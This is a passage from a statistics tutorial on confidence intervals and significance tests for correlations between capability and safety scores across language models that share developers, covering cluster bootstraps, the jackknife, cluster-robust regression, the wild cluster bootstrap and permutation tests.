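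Holding the weights fixed gives an interval only for the correlation with this particular weighted sum. That is legitimate if the researcher says so. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), for example, keeps its fitted representation and scaling fixed across resamples and describes the results as conditional on them. Such an interval doesn't account for the possibility that other developers' models would have led to a different definition of capability.

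In the 26-model panel, this omission probably matters little. The correlations that Ren and colleagues report between each benchmark and the capability score imply weights from about 0.21 for MATH, a set of competition problems, to 0.31 for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 0.29 for each benchmark if the weights were equal. Moderate changes to weights like these would leave most models in nearly the same order. The omission matters more for a score built from a few weakly related benchmarks.

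Refitting also assumes that the models are a sample from a larger population. *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Learned Feature Embeddings* (2022) contrasts this approach with one that treats the rows of the table as the whole population and simulates only measurement noise.

### From resamples to an interval

The percentile interval is the simplest, running from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the $r^*$ values. It always stays between −1 and 1, and it gives equivalent answers whether the researcher works with correlations or with Fisher's $z$.

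The percentile interval's main fault is that it is too narrow in small samples. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives two reasons, which are easiest to see for an average of $n$ independent values. The bootstrap in effect divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when it estimates the variance, which multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. The interval also ignores error in the estimated spread, whereas the usual t interval allows for it by using a multiplier larger than 1.96. With equally sized families, the number of families, G, takes the place of $n$, and the percentile interval for an average is typically about 78% as wide as the t interval when G = 8, and 37% as wide when G = 3.

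Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval compensates by going further into the tails. For a 95% interval, the lower tail probability becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\tfrac{G}{G-1}}\;t_{G-1}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $t_{G-1}$ is the usual multiplier from the t distribution. Eight families call for the 0.6th and 99.4th percentiles, and five for roughly the 0.1st and 99.9th. With three families, the formula asks for an event with a probability of about one in 15 million, but there are only 27 equally likely draws.

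Bias-corrected intervals, including the fuller BCa version, adjust for resampled correlations that fall more often on one side of the original one, but they don't correct for the narrowness. Suppose 60% of the resampled correlations fall below the original, where an unbiased procedure would put about half. The correction converts 60% to its position on the normal curve, 0.253, and shifts both cut-offs by twice that amount. The interval then uses the 7.3rd and 99.3rd percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. BCa also adjusts for a standard error that changes with the true correlation, and it estimates that change by leaving out one family at a time.

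The reverse percentile interval reflects the percentile interval around the estimate, so it reaches as far below the estimate as the percentile interval reaches above it. Hesterberg advises against using it in practice. In the earlier example of six models in three families, with a pooled correlation of −0.83, it would run from −2.66 to −0.79, although a correlation cannot be below −1.

Studentised intervals, also called bootstrap-t intervals, do allow for error in the standard error. Each resample supplies its own standard error $s^*$ as well as its own estimate, and the researcher computes

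$$t^*=\frac{z^*-z}{s^*}.$$

If $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of $t^*$ and $s$ is the standard error in the original data, the interval runs from $z-q_{0.975}\,s$ to $z-q_{0.025}\,s$. In Hesterberg's simulations of averages, this method had the most accurate coverage overall. But he notes that it performs poorly for correlations unless the researcher transforms them first, so the formula uses Fisher's $z$.

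The transformation matters most near 1 and −1. Ren and colleagues separately scored a set of base models that includes a close counterpart to every chat model in the panel. Pearson's correlation between the two sets of capability scores is 0.955. Fisher's formula for independent models gives an interval from 0.90 to 0.98, which extends more than twice as far below 0.955 as above it. A symmetric interval around 0.955 would be wrong at both ends, and with a larger standard error it would extend past 1.

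Studentising can give badly wrong results when a few resamples have tiny or unstable standard errors. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence*, the standard test of one effect on harmful answers gave a p-value of 0.025, while the studentised bootstrap gave 0.18, even though the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples as in the original data. A few resamples contained almost no variation in the outcome, so their standard errors were unreliable.

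MacKinnon and colleagues describe a simpler option, which is to multiply the standard deviation of the resampled estimates by the t multiplier with G − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight families, that multiplier is 2.36 instead of 1.96. Calculating the interval on $z$ and converting it back keeps it between −1 and 1, and the larger multiplier corrects part of the narrowness. The interval still depends on how well the resamples represent the variation between families.

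### What eight developers can generate

Drawing eight times with replacement from eight developers can produce 16.8 million ordered sequences, but order doesn't affect a correlation, so only 6,435 resamples are distinct. A computer could evaluate all of them, weighting each by its probability, with less work than 10,000 random resamples and no simulation error. Taking more random resamples reduces only that simulation error.

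| Number of families | Distinct resamples | Chance that a given family is absent | Chance that every draw is the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 1 in 9 |
| 5 | 126 | 33% | 1 in 625 |
| 8 | 6,435 | 34% | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 20 | 69 billion | 36% | negligible |

Even with thousands of distinct resamples, a single large family can dominate. Alibaba's eight models are absent from 34% of resamples, appear once in 39%, and appear two or more times in 26%. If Alibaba's models follow a different pattern from the rest, the histogram of $r^*$ may have a hump for each of these cases. MacKinnon and colleagues repeat Cameron and Miller's advice to look at this histogram, because several humps suggest that it approximates the true sampling distribution poorly.

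The number of models and the mix of large and small families also change between resamples. The real study had 26 models from eight developers, but resamples often have anywhere from 20 to 32 models, and a typical one includes only about five of the developers. In extremely unlikely cases, a resample could contain eight copies of Databricks, for a total of eight models, or eight copies of Alibaba, for a total of 64. For a regression slope, MacKinnon and colleagues prefer a bootstrap that keeps every family in place, partly because resamples vary in this way.

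With three families the method breaks down completely. In the six-model example, one resample in nine contains a single family, and within any one family the correlation is +1. The complete bootstrap distribution has just four values:

| Resampled correlation | Probability |
|---|---|
| −0.87 | 22% |
| −0.83 | 22% |
| −0.56 | 44% |
| +1 | 11% |

The 95% percentile interval therefore runs from −0.87 to +1. The studentised interval is no better, because Fisher's $z$ is infinite when $r^*$ is 1, and the standard error between identical copies of one family is zero.

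If a family has only one model, the correlation is undefined in any resample made up entirely of copies of that model. *Beyond Detection* omits resamples in which a statistic is undefined. This is harmless if it happens a few times in 10,000, but researchers should report how many resamples they omitted, since those are the least varied. For very small samples, Hesterberg advises that it may be better to make additional assumptions than to bootstrap.

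### Resampling in two stages

Some studies resample twice, first drawing families and then drawing models with replacement within each chosen family. The first draw represents uncertainty about which developers are in the study, and the second represents uncertainty about which models each developer happened to release.

The second draw, of models within each resampled family, counts the variation within families roughly twice. Consider an average across G families with $m$ models each. As before, let $b$ be the variance between families and $w$ the variance within them. A family's average has variance $b+w/m$. The $w/m$ term arises because the average depends on which models the family happened to release. Resampling whole families already includes both terms, and drawing models again within each family adds roughly another $w/m$.

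The panel's capability scores, where $b$ is 1.40 and $w$ is 8.00, give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If each of the eight developers had 3.25 models, resampling families alone would give a standard error about 6% too small on average, because of the narrowness described earlier. Resampling in two stages would make it about 15% too large. Two-stage resampling may therefore be safer with few families, but only because one error offsets another. It also adds no variation within Databricks, which has only one model to draw.

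Another possible second stage is to resample the test questions. A cluster bootstrap of MT-Bench scores keeps the same 80 questions throughout, so it doesn't measure how the correlation would change with 80 new ones. To include this uncertainty, a researcher should draw one set of questions per resample and rescore every model on it. All 26 models answered the same questions, so drawing a separate set for each model would lose the effect of question difficulty that the models share.

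The choice of which unit to resample can greatly change the width of the interval. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether a model's answers are more often right when it gives the same answer repeatedly. In the main study, 53 students each ran OpenAI models many times on an assigned set of problems. For GPT-4.1 mini on competition mathematics, the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.59. The interval was 0.37 to 0.75 when Ding resampled students and then problems within each student's set, and 0.53 to 0.65 when Ding resampled only the problems. Ding notes that the two-stage version still does not fully account for different students having worked on the same problems.

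Resampling items within groups as a second stage cannot make up for having too few groups in the first. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) resamples sentence templates and then items within them, but it has only three or four templates, so it also reports item-level intervals.

### When each data point is a pair of models

Some studies correlate properties of pairs of models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. They measured the difference between two models' texts by how much better a program compresses them together than separately, after adjusting for which characters the texts contain. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, which looks like a large sample.

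However, each model belongs to 37 of those pairs, so one model's unusual mistakes affect all 37 at once. Resampling pairs would hide this dependence, because a model would practically never lose all of its pairs in the same resample. Suppose that half the variance of a pair's outcome comes from the two models' individual tendencies and half is specific to the pair. The true variance of the average outcome would then be about 19 times what 703 independent pairs would give. The variance of a correlation may increase less than that of an average, as it does with families.

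Tieman and Markou therefore draw 38 models with replacement and rebuild the pairs from them. A model drawn twice contributes two copies of all its pairs with other models. They leave out pairs between a model and its own copy, because a model is perfectly similar to itself and the pair would be a false data point. Any given model, along with all its pairs, is absent from 36% of resamples.

With this method, the relationship was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. A negative relationship means that models that wrote more differently shared fewer mistakes. The paper's headline interval, from −0.309 to −0.122 around an average correlation of −0.216, is instead a t interval that treats the ten benchmark results as the sample. It therefore reflects variation between benchmarks for these 38 models and gives little information about a new set of models.

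Their bootstrap also draws models one at a time, as if models from the same developer were unrelated. A researcher could instead draw whole families, rebuild all the pairs, and again omit any pair that matches a model with its own copy.

### Leaving out one family at a time

A much simpler check is to remove each family in turn and recompute the correlation, refitting the capability score if there is one. This shows how much the result depends on any one family. If a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.1 without Alibaba, readers should know that, whatever the confidence interval is.

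The base and chat scores in the 26-model panel make a good test, because their relation shows strong family resemblance. Relative to the line that best predicts chat scores from base scores, seven of Alibaba's eight chat models are below and all three of Mistral's are above. The residuals have an intraclass correlation of about 0.57, slightly above the 0.5 that served as an illustration earlier. Even so, the correlation of 0.955 hardly changes when a developer is removed. It ranges from 0.952 without Meta to 0.962 without DeepSeek. (These figures keep the published capability scores fixed.)

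It would be a mistake to read 0.952 to 0.962 as a confidence interval. Any two of these results have six of the eight developers in common, so they are bound to be similar. In an average of G equal families, removing one moves the result by only 1/(G − 1) of that family's distance from the average. The standard deviation of the leave-one-out results has to be multiplied by $(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$ to give the standard error, which is a factor of 2.5 for eight families and 4.2 for twenty. The jackknife does this rescaling. If $z_{(g)}$ is the transformed correlation without family $g$, then

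$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(z_{(g)}-z\right)^2}.$$

For the base and chat scores this gives 0.116. With the t multiplier for eight families, the interval runs from 0.92 to 0.97, about five times as wide as the leave-one-out range.

That interval is still narrower than the 0.90 to 0.98 from Fisher's formula, which ignores families. One reason is that Alibaba's shared shortfall mostly cancels out, as described earlier. Chance may be another, because even under ideal conditions a standard error estimated from eight families can easily be from half to one and a half times the true value. Reporting the wider interval is the cautious choice.

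*MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) reports both a leave-one-out range and a bootstrap interval for AI systems that predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. The families here are protein families. For the Boltz-2 system, the correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.615 higher for proteins from heavily studied families than for proteins with no relatives in the database. Removing each of the seven heavily studied families in turn gave gaps from 0.559 to 0.702, so none of these families alone accounted for the gap. The bootstrap interval for the gap ran from 0.12 to 1.01.

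## Can a regression test work with only a handful of families?

Resampling whole families works badly when there are few of them. Regression methods instead keep every model in the data and fit a line relating safety to capability. They then estimate the slope's uncertainty, allowing errors within a family to be correlated in any way. Economists, who often have data from only five or ten states or provinces, have developed several versions of these methods for small numbers of groups.

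### From a correlation to a slope

When both scores are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the slope $\hat\beta$ of the line that predicts a model's safety $y_i$ from its capability $x_i$ equals the correlation, so we can test whether the correlation is zero by testing whether the slope is zero. The test uses the t statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error. Rescaling either score changes the slope and its standard error by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the test.

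Confidence intervals are less interchangeable, because a regression treats the two standard deviations used in the rescaling as known, even though they are estimated from the same models as the correlation. This has little effect when the correlation is near zero but a large effect when it is near 1. For MT-Bench, the usual regression formula for independent models gives a standard error of 0.13, while Fisher's method implies about 0.08. The methods in this section are therefore best for testing whether there is any correlation. For an interval around a high correlation, the jackknife on Fisher's $z$ is a better choice.

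If we use ranks instead of scores, the families are no longer strictly independent, because a strong new model from one developer moves every weaker model from every other developer down a place. None of the theory below was written for ranks, so it is only approximate when applied to them.

### A standard error built from family totals

Let $\hat u_i=y_i-\hat\beta x_i$ be the residual of model $i$. Each family's pull on the line is the sum

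$$s_g=\sum_{i\in g}x_i\hat u_i,$$

which economists call the family's score. A positive total means that the family tilts the line upwards. If a developer's errors reinforce each other, its total is large, and if they cancel, as Alibaba's shared errors mostly do, it is small. The researcher doesn't need to know how the errors within a family are related, because the total already reflects it.

The most common cluster-robust variance estimator, CV1, squares these totals and adds them up:

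$$\text{CV}_1=\frac{G(n-1)}{(G-1)(n-2)}\cdot\frac{\sum_g s_g^2}{\left(\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}.$$

The first fraction corrects for small samples and equals 1.19 for 26 models in eight families. The correction is often too weak because a large family pulls the fitted line towards itself. Its residuals are then smaller than its true errors, which makes its total too small.

CV3 deals with this by applying the family jackknife to the slope. If $\hat\beta^{(g)}$ is the slope without family $g$, then

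$$\text{CV}_3=\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{g}\left(\hat\beta^{(g)}-\hat\beta\right)^2.$$

MacKinnon and colleagues report that tests based on CV3 are typically the most reliable of this type, though they are sometimes too cautious.

With either estimator, researchers usually compare the t statistic with a t distribution on G − 1 degrees of freedom. To be significant at the 5% level, the slope must then be at least 2.09 standard errors from zero with twenty families, 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three. The theory behind this choice assumes that families are equal in size and that dependence within them is weak. A shift shared by all of one developer's models violates the second assumption. Some statisticians instead estimate the degrees of freedom from the data, and the estimate can be far below G − 1 when one family dominates.

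The two estimators can differ widely, as they do for the six models from the earlier example. The pooled slope is −0.83, and the three family totals are −0.46, 0.91 and −0.46. Least squares always makes these totals add up to zero, which leaves them little room to vary when there are only three families. CV1 gives a standard error of 0.088, less than a third of the 0.28 from the ordinary formula for independent models. Leaving out each family in turn changes the slope to −0.60, −0.88 and −0.60, from which CV3 calculates a standard error of 0.27. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true slope is zero) is 0.011 with CV1 and 0.090 with CV3.

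### Flipping whole families

The wild cluster bootstrap replaces the t distribution with one built from the data. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller introduced it in 2008, and the version that economists now recommend imposes the null hypothesis, which here is a slope of zero. It works as follows:

1. Fit the ordinary line and compute the slope's t statistic with CV1 or CV3.
2. Fit the line again with the slope forced to zero. All that remains is the average safety score, so each model's restricted residual is its distance from that average.
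3. Toss a coin for each family. On heads, leave the family's restricted residuals alone, and on tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
4. Add the residuals back to the average to make an artificial set of safety scores. The capability scores stay the same.
5. Fit an ordinary line to the artificial scores and compute its t statistic in the same way as in step 1.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every combination of signs, or for at least 9,999 random ones if there are too many. The p-value is the share of t statistics that are at least as large in absolute value as the original.

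Flipping a family's residuals together preserves the similarity between its models. If all of Alibaba's models are safer than average, they are either all safer or all less safe in the artificial data. The artificial data have no true relation between capability and safety, so their t statistics show what chance alone would produce. Imposing the null matters because residuals from the ordinary regression line are a worse guide to what the data would look like if the slope were zero.

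Each family appears exactly once in every artificial dataset, with its real number of models and their real capability scores, so Alibaba always has eight models and Databricks one. MacKinnon and colleagues think this surely contributes to the method's advantage over resampling families, because differences in family size are often the main reason clustered tests go wrong, and every artificial dataset reproduces those differences.

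In the six-model example, the three families have eight sign patterns. Keeping every sign gives the original slope of −0.83. Flipping only the middle family gives −0.89, with a t statistic even larger in magnitude. Flipping only the first or only the third family gives a slope of 0.03. Reversing every sign in a pattern gives the same t statistic with the opposite sign, so four of the eight patterns are at least as extreme as the data, and the p-value is 0.50.

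| Method, applied to the same six models | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, models independent | 0.28 | 0.042 |
| CV1, two degrees of freedom | 0.088 | 0.011 |
| CV3, two degrees of freedom | 0.27 | 0.090 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | none needed | 0.50 |

Three families are too few for any of these methods, and the example is deliberately extreme. But a researcher who ran only the most common clustered test would have reported a strongly significant result.

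If the safety scores are ranks, step 4 can produce ties and gaps. With 26 models the average rank is 13.5, so flipping a family changes rank 26 to rank 1 and rank 25 to rank 2, and models in other families may already hold those ranks. Leaving the ties and gaps in is simplest, since the regression only requires numbers.

The method can also produce a confidence interval. The researcher repeats the test for other values of the slope, computing new restricted residuals each time, and keeps every value that the test does not reject. With five families or fewer, this gives no useful 95% interval, because there are too few distinct resamples for the test to reject any value at the 5% level.

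### How small can the p-value get?

With G families, there are $2^G$ sign patterns. Flipping no signs reproduces the original t statistic, and flipping all of them reverses its sign. At least two patterns therefore always give a t statistic as extreme as the original, so a two-sided p-value cannot be less than $2/2^G$.

| Families | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value | Patterns with Webb's weights |
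|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 | 216 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 1,296 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 | 7,776 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 46,656 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.000002 | 3.7 million billion |

With five families, the test can't reject any candidate slope at the 5% level, however strong the relation is. No slope can therefore be significant, and the 95% interval is the whole number line. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) proves a matching result for a related kind of regression. Its test can detect effects at the 10% level if at least five clusters are informative about the slope, and at the 5% level if at least six are.

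Software can hide this limit. A program that draws 999 random patterns from a set of 32 will draw each one about 31 times, so the p-value depends on how the program treats ties. If it counts only t statistics strictly larger than the original, it can report a p-value of 0 when the correct answer is 0.0625. *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors* (Webb, 2014) recommends treating such a p-value as an interval. Here the interval runs from 0 to 0.0625, and only the upper end is safe to use.

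Webb's remedy is to multiply each family's residuals by one of six numbers instead of two. The numbers are

$$\pm\sqrt{3/2},\qquad \pm1,\qquad \pm\sqrt{1/2},$$

or about ±1.22, ±1 and ±0.71, each with probability 1/6. Like a coin toss between 1 and −1, they have mean 0 and variance 1, so the artificial residuals are as spread out on average as the real ones. Five families now have 7,776 patterns. Six of these multiply every family by the same number, which leaves the size of the t statistic unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 6/7,776, or about 0.0008. Stata, a statistics package, offers these weights as an option, but its default is the two-point version.

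Webb applied both versions to tax credits for new graduates in Canada, using two provinces that had introduced the credits and two that had not. The share of young people with a university degree appeared to fall by about 11 per thousand. Two-point weights gave only 16 patterns, so although the result was the most extreme possible, its p-value could be anywhere between 0 and 0.125. With six-point weights, the p-value was between 0.042 and 0.043.

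The p-value is more precise, and the result is now significant, because the method also includes cases where each province's errors are 22% larger or 29% smaller. The data still come from only four provinces. Webb's weights solve the problem of coarse p-values, but they can't make up for having few families, for one family dominating the slope, or for families that depend on each other. In Webb's simulations with five clusters, the six-point test still rejected true null hypotheses 7% of the time instead of 5%.

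### One slope per family

A different approach is to fit a separate line in each family and treat the slopes as the data. Ibragimov and Müller, in *t-statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, proposed this for estimates of any kind. If the slopes are $b_1,\dots,b_G$, with average $\bar b$ and standard deviation $s_b$, the test statistic is the one from an introductory statistics course,

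$$t=\frac{\sqrt G\,\bar b}{s_b},$$

again with G − 1 degrees of freedom. Errors within a family may be related in complicated ways, but each family supplies only one number, and the numbers are independent if the families are.

The ordinary t test assumes that all the slopes are equally precise, which can't be true if one comes from eight models and another from two. Ibragimov and Müller rely on a proof by Bakirov and Székely that unequal precision doesn't produce extra false positives at significance levels of 5% or lower, as long as the slopes are independent and normally distributed. It can make the test too cautious, however.

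Suppose five developers have slopes of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.4, in standard deviations of safety per standard deviation of capability. The scores should be standardised once across the whole panel, so that a slope of 0.5 means the same thing in every family. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.394, so the standard error is 0.394/√5 = 0.176 and t is 2.84. With four degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.047 and the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99.

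Canay, Romano and Shaikh proposed a test in 2017 that uses the same slopes but doesn't assume they are normally distributed. It assumes only that, if the true slope is zero, each family's estimate is as likely to be 0.8 as −0.8, and likewise for any other value. Then all 32 ways of assigning signs to the five slopes are equally likely, and the p-value is the share of them whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) gives the general proof that such a test never exceeds its stated false-positive rate, even in tiny samples.

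The real slopes add up to 2.5. If all five were positive, they would add up to 2.7, the largest possible total. Making any slope other than the 0.1 negative brings the total down to 1.9 or less, so only two patterns reach 2.5: the real one and the one with every slope positive. Flipping every sign in these two gives two more patterns with totals just as far from zero, so the p-value is 4/32, or 0.125. Using the t statistic instead of the average would give the same p-value, because flipping signs doesn't change the sum of the squares, so both measures rank the patterns identically.

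| Five slopes | t | p from the t test | p from sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 | 2.84 | 0.047 | 0.125 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | 3.76 | 0.020 | 0.0625 |

The t test gives a p-value of 0.047 and the sign-flip test gives 0.125 because only the t test assumes that the slopes are normally distributed. It estimates the spread from the five slopes and uses the normal distribution to calculate how often five such values would average so far from zero. If the slopes were all between 0.49 and 0.51, the t test would give a tiny p-value. The sign-flip test would still give 0.0625, since five random signs all match one time in 16. The significance of the 0.047 depends on normality, which five slopes are far too few to check. I would report both p-values and describe the evidence as suggestive.

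A sign-flip test on five slopes can have a false-positive rate of exactly 5% if it rejects the null hypothesis with probability 0.8 when all five slopes have the same sign. Under the null hypothesis, all five signs match with probability 1/16, and 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05. Few people would want to use this test, because its result can depend on a random number.

### Small families and different slopes

A family with one model has no slope, so Databricks drops out of the 26-model panel and seven developers remain. In a family with two models, the line passes exactly through both points, leaving no residuals for judging the slope's precision. Both tests can still use that slope, since neither needs a standard error for each family, but it may be very noisy.

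Suppose that residuals in the panel have a standard deviation of 0.9 after each developer's shared shift is removed. Alibaba's slope, from eight models with a wide range of capability, would have a standard error of about 0.3. The slope for 01.AI, whose two models are fairly close in capability, would have a standard error of about 1.6. Averaging the developers' slopes with equal weights would give a standard error of about 0.37, and the three developers with two models each would contribute over three quarters of the variance. A single regression with a separate intercept for each developer and a common slope would give more weight to the more precise slopes and have a standard error of about 0.22.

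Leaving out the two-model families would reduce the noise, but it would also reduce the number of slopes from seven to four. The lowest p-value the sign-flip test could then give is 0.125. Ibragimov and Müller suggest merging clusters when some are too small to give an estimate, but merging developers creates a slope that partly reflects differences between them. The researcher should choose a rule for handling small families before looking at the slopes.

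The average slope also describes the relation within families, not the pooled correlation. In the six-model example, all three families have a slope of +1. Because the slopes don't vary, the t statistic is positive and infinite, but the sign-flip p-value is 0.25.

The null hypothesis also needs careful wording if developers' true slopes differ. For a fixed set of developers, both tests assume that all the true slopes are equal. Without that assumption, the researcher has to treat the slopes as draws from a wider population of developers and test whether the population's average slope is zero. The estimates then vary around that average because of both differences between developers and noise within each one, and this combined variation must be normal or symmetric.

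### When does the wild bootstrap have a guarantee?

For years, economists used the wild cluster bootstrap with five to nineteen clusters, although its theory assumed that the number of clusters grew without limit. In *The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2021) supplied a theory for few clusters by keeping their number fixed and letting the number of observations in each one grow. They showed that the method then behaves like a sign-flip test. Flipping the signs of a family's restricted residuals flips the sign of its contribution to the slope, and with enough data those contributions are approximately normal, hence symmetric.

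Under their conditions, a test based on the slope itself does not exceed its stated false-positive rate, but a test based on the t statistic may exceed it by up to $2^{1-G}$, which is 0.8 percentage points for eight families. These results require the two-point weights and residuals computed with the null imposed, and they do not extend to Webb's weights.

Canay and colleagues set several conditions, and a panel of model suites can fail most of them. Each cluster must contain many observations that are only weakly related, so that its contribution to the slope is nearly normal, but half of the eight developers in the panel have only one or two models. Cluster sizes may differ, but not dramatically, and here the largest cluster is eight times the size of the smallest.

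Clusters must also have similar predictors, which for a regression with one common intercept means that average capability must be the same in every family. In the panel, the averages run from −2.61 for Google to 3.59 for Databricks. Any set of developers is likely to show similar differences, since some release only large models while others focus on models that run on a laptop. A shift shared by all of one developer's models also violates the theory's assumptions, because it doesn't average out as the developer releases more models.

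Giving each developer its own intercept fixes both problems, but it changes the question to whether the more capable of two models from the same developer is safer. It also makes Databricks fit perfectly, so its residual is zero and flipping the sign has no effect. This leaves seven informative families and doubles the smallest possible p-value to 0.016.

Separate intercepts may not be enough if the regression includes another variable, such as release date. The relation between capability and release date must then be the same within every developer. This condition fails if one developer releases its whole range on one day and another starts with small models and scales up over a year. Capability must also vary within every family, which excludes a family of fine-tuned models with nearly the same score. For a fixed set of developers, the slope must also be the same in each.

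These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the test can still work when they fail. But without them the test has no guarantee, and simulations are the only evidence that it works.

The worst case is a predictor that varies only between companies. Suppose only one of eight developers has published a safety policy, and a researcher compares its models with everyone else's. The fitted line passes exactly through that developer's average, so its residuals add up to zero and CV1 includes no uncertainty about that average. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. CV3 can't be computed, because once that developer is left out, no remaining developer has a policy.

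The wild cluster bootstrap fails in the opposite direction and almost never rejects the null hypothesis. Forcing the effect to zero puts the whole difference in that one developer's residuals. Every artificial dataset then contains a difference about as large as the real one, in one direction or the other, so the real result looks ordinary.

A separate slope can't be estimated for each developer here, because the predictor doesn't vary within any developer. Ibragimov and Müller's *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters* instead compares two groups of clusters. The researcher would compute an average refusal rate for each developer and run a two-sample t test between those with a policy and those without. Each group needs at least two developers to estimate the variation within it.

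## What does a permutation test show when the models are related?

A permutation test compares an observed correlation with the correlations that arise when the same scores are paired at random. It needs no formula for the standard error, and the scores don't have to be normally distributed, which makes it attractive for small panels. The ordinary version has four steps:

1. Compute the correlation between capability and safety.
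2. Leave the capability scores in place and deal the safety scores out to the models again in random order.
3. Recompute the correlation, and repeat step 2 thousands of times.
4. Calculate the p-value as the share of arrangements, including the original one, whose correlation is at least as far from zero as the original.

Including the original arrangement prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With 9,999 shuffles plus the original, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (Yu and Hutson, 2020) gives a procedure for rank correlations that leaves out the original and counts only strictly larger values, so software that follows it literally can report p = 0.

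The null hypothesis is that safety is independent of capability and that every arrangement of the safety scores was equally likely. If so, the observed correlation is equally likely to have any rank among the correlations from all arrangements, so it falls in the most extreme 5% at most 5% of the time, however few models there are.

Ronald Fisher's tea-tasting experiment shows where such a guarantee can come from. As Ritzwoller and colleagues retell it, one of Fisher's colleagues claimed to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a guesser would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70. Fisher knew that the 70 arrangements were equally likely because he had randomised the cups. Nobody assigned capability to AI models at random, so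 for a panel of models, it is an assumption about how the scores arose that all arrangements are equally likely.

### Shuffling relatives

Statisticians call units exchangeable if swapping their labels leaves the joint probability of the data unchanged. This is a weaker condition than independence. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, note that normally distributed errors are still exchangeable if they all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. If all 26 chat models resembled each other equally, free shuffling would be valid.

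Shared lineage violates exchangeability because two Qwen models resemble each other more than a Qwen model resembles a Falcon model. If Alibaba's training makes its eight models unusually safe, their high safety scores are clustered within one developer. An unrestricted shuffle scatters those scores across all eight developers, so the shuffled panels lack the real panel's clustering and their correlations vary too little.

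*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) tested free shuffling on simulated data from nine families, each with four siblings, two of them identical twins. The two variables had no true relation to each other. When both had a correlation of 0.8 between identical twins and 0.4 between other siblings, free shuffling at the 5% level gave 10.4% false positives. When either variable had no family resemblance, the rate stayed at about 5%. Moulton's formula predicts this pattern because it multiplies the two variables' family resemblances, and it gives 10.5% for the first case.

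The same paper applied both kinds of shuffling to brain scans of about 500 people, many of them siblings. With free shuffling, the area or thickness of the cortex correlated significantly with height, weight or body mass index in four small regions. When shuffling was restricted to preserve the family structure, none of the four correlations was significant. Winkler and colleagues consider them probable false positives, partly because earlier studies had not reported them. This is plausible but not certain, because restricted shuffling also misses more real effects. Adjusting for the six pairs of measurements tested would have removed the four findings even with free shuffling.

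### Uncorrelated but not independent

The ordinary permutation test can also fail when the models are unrelated. Its null hypothesis is that the two variables are independent, but researchers usually want to test whether their correlation is zero, and variables can be uncorrelated without being independent.

Suppose that capability and safety have a correlation of 0.9 in half the models of a large population and −0.9 in the other half. The overall correlation is zero. But models with extreme capability also have extreme safety, either high or low, and these models have the most influence on a sample correlation. If a sample includes a few more extreme models from the first half than from the second, its correlation will be well above zero. Shuffling the scores pairs extreme capability with ordinary safety, so the shuffled correlations stay closer to zero than the correlations in real samples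 would.

DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, describe the mismatch with a single quantity,

$$\tau^2=\frac{E\left[(X-\mu_X)^2(Y-\mu_Y)^2\right]}{\sigma_X^2\,\sigma_Y^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the two scores. In large samples, a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard deviation of $\tau/\sqrt n$, while the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. The two agree if $\tau=1$, as it is when the variables are independent. In the example with the two lines, and with normally distributed scores, $\tau^2$ is $1+2\times0.9^2=2.62$, so real correlations vary 1.6 times as much as shuffled ones. Collecting more models doesn't help, because the ratio stays the same.

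Their remedy is to studentise, which means dividing the correlation by an estimate of its own variability:

$$S=\frac{\sqrt n\,r}{\hat\tau}.$$

The researcher computes $\hat\tau$ from the sample averages, recomputes it for every shuffle, and gets the p-value by comparing the original $S$ with its values in the shuffles. This test is still exact if the variables are independent, and if they are only uncorrelated, its false-positive rate approaches the correct one as the sample grows.

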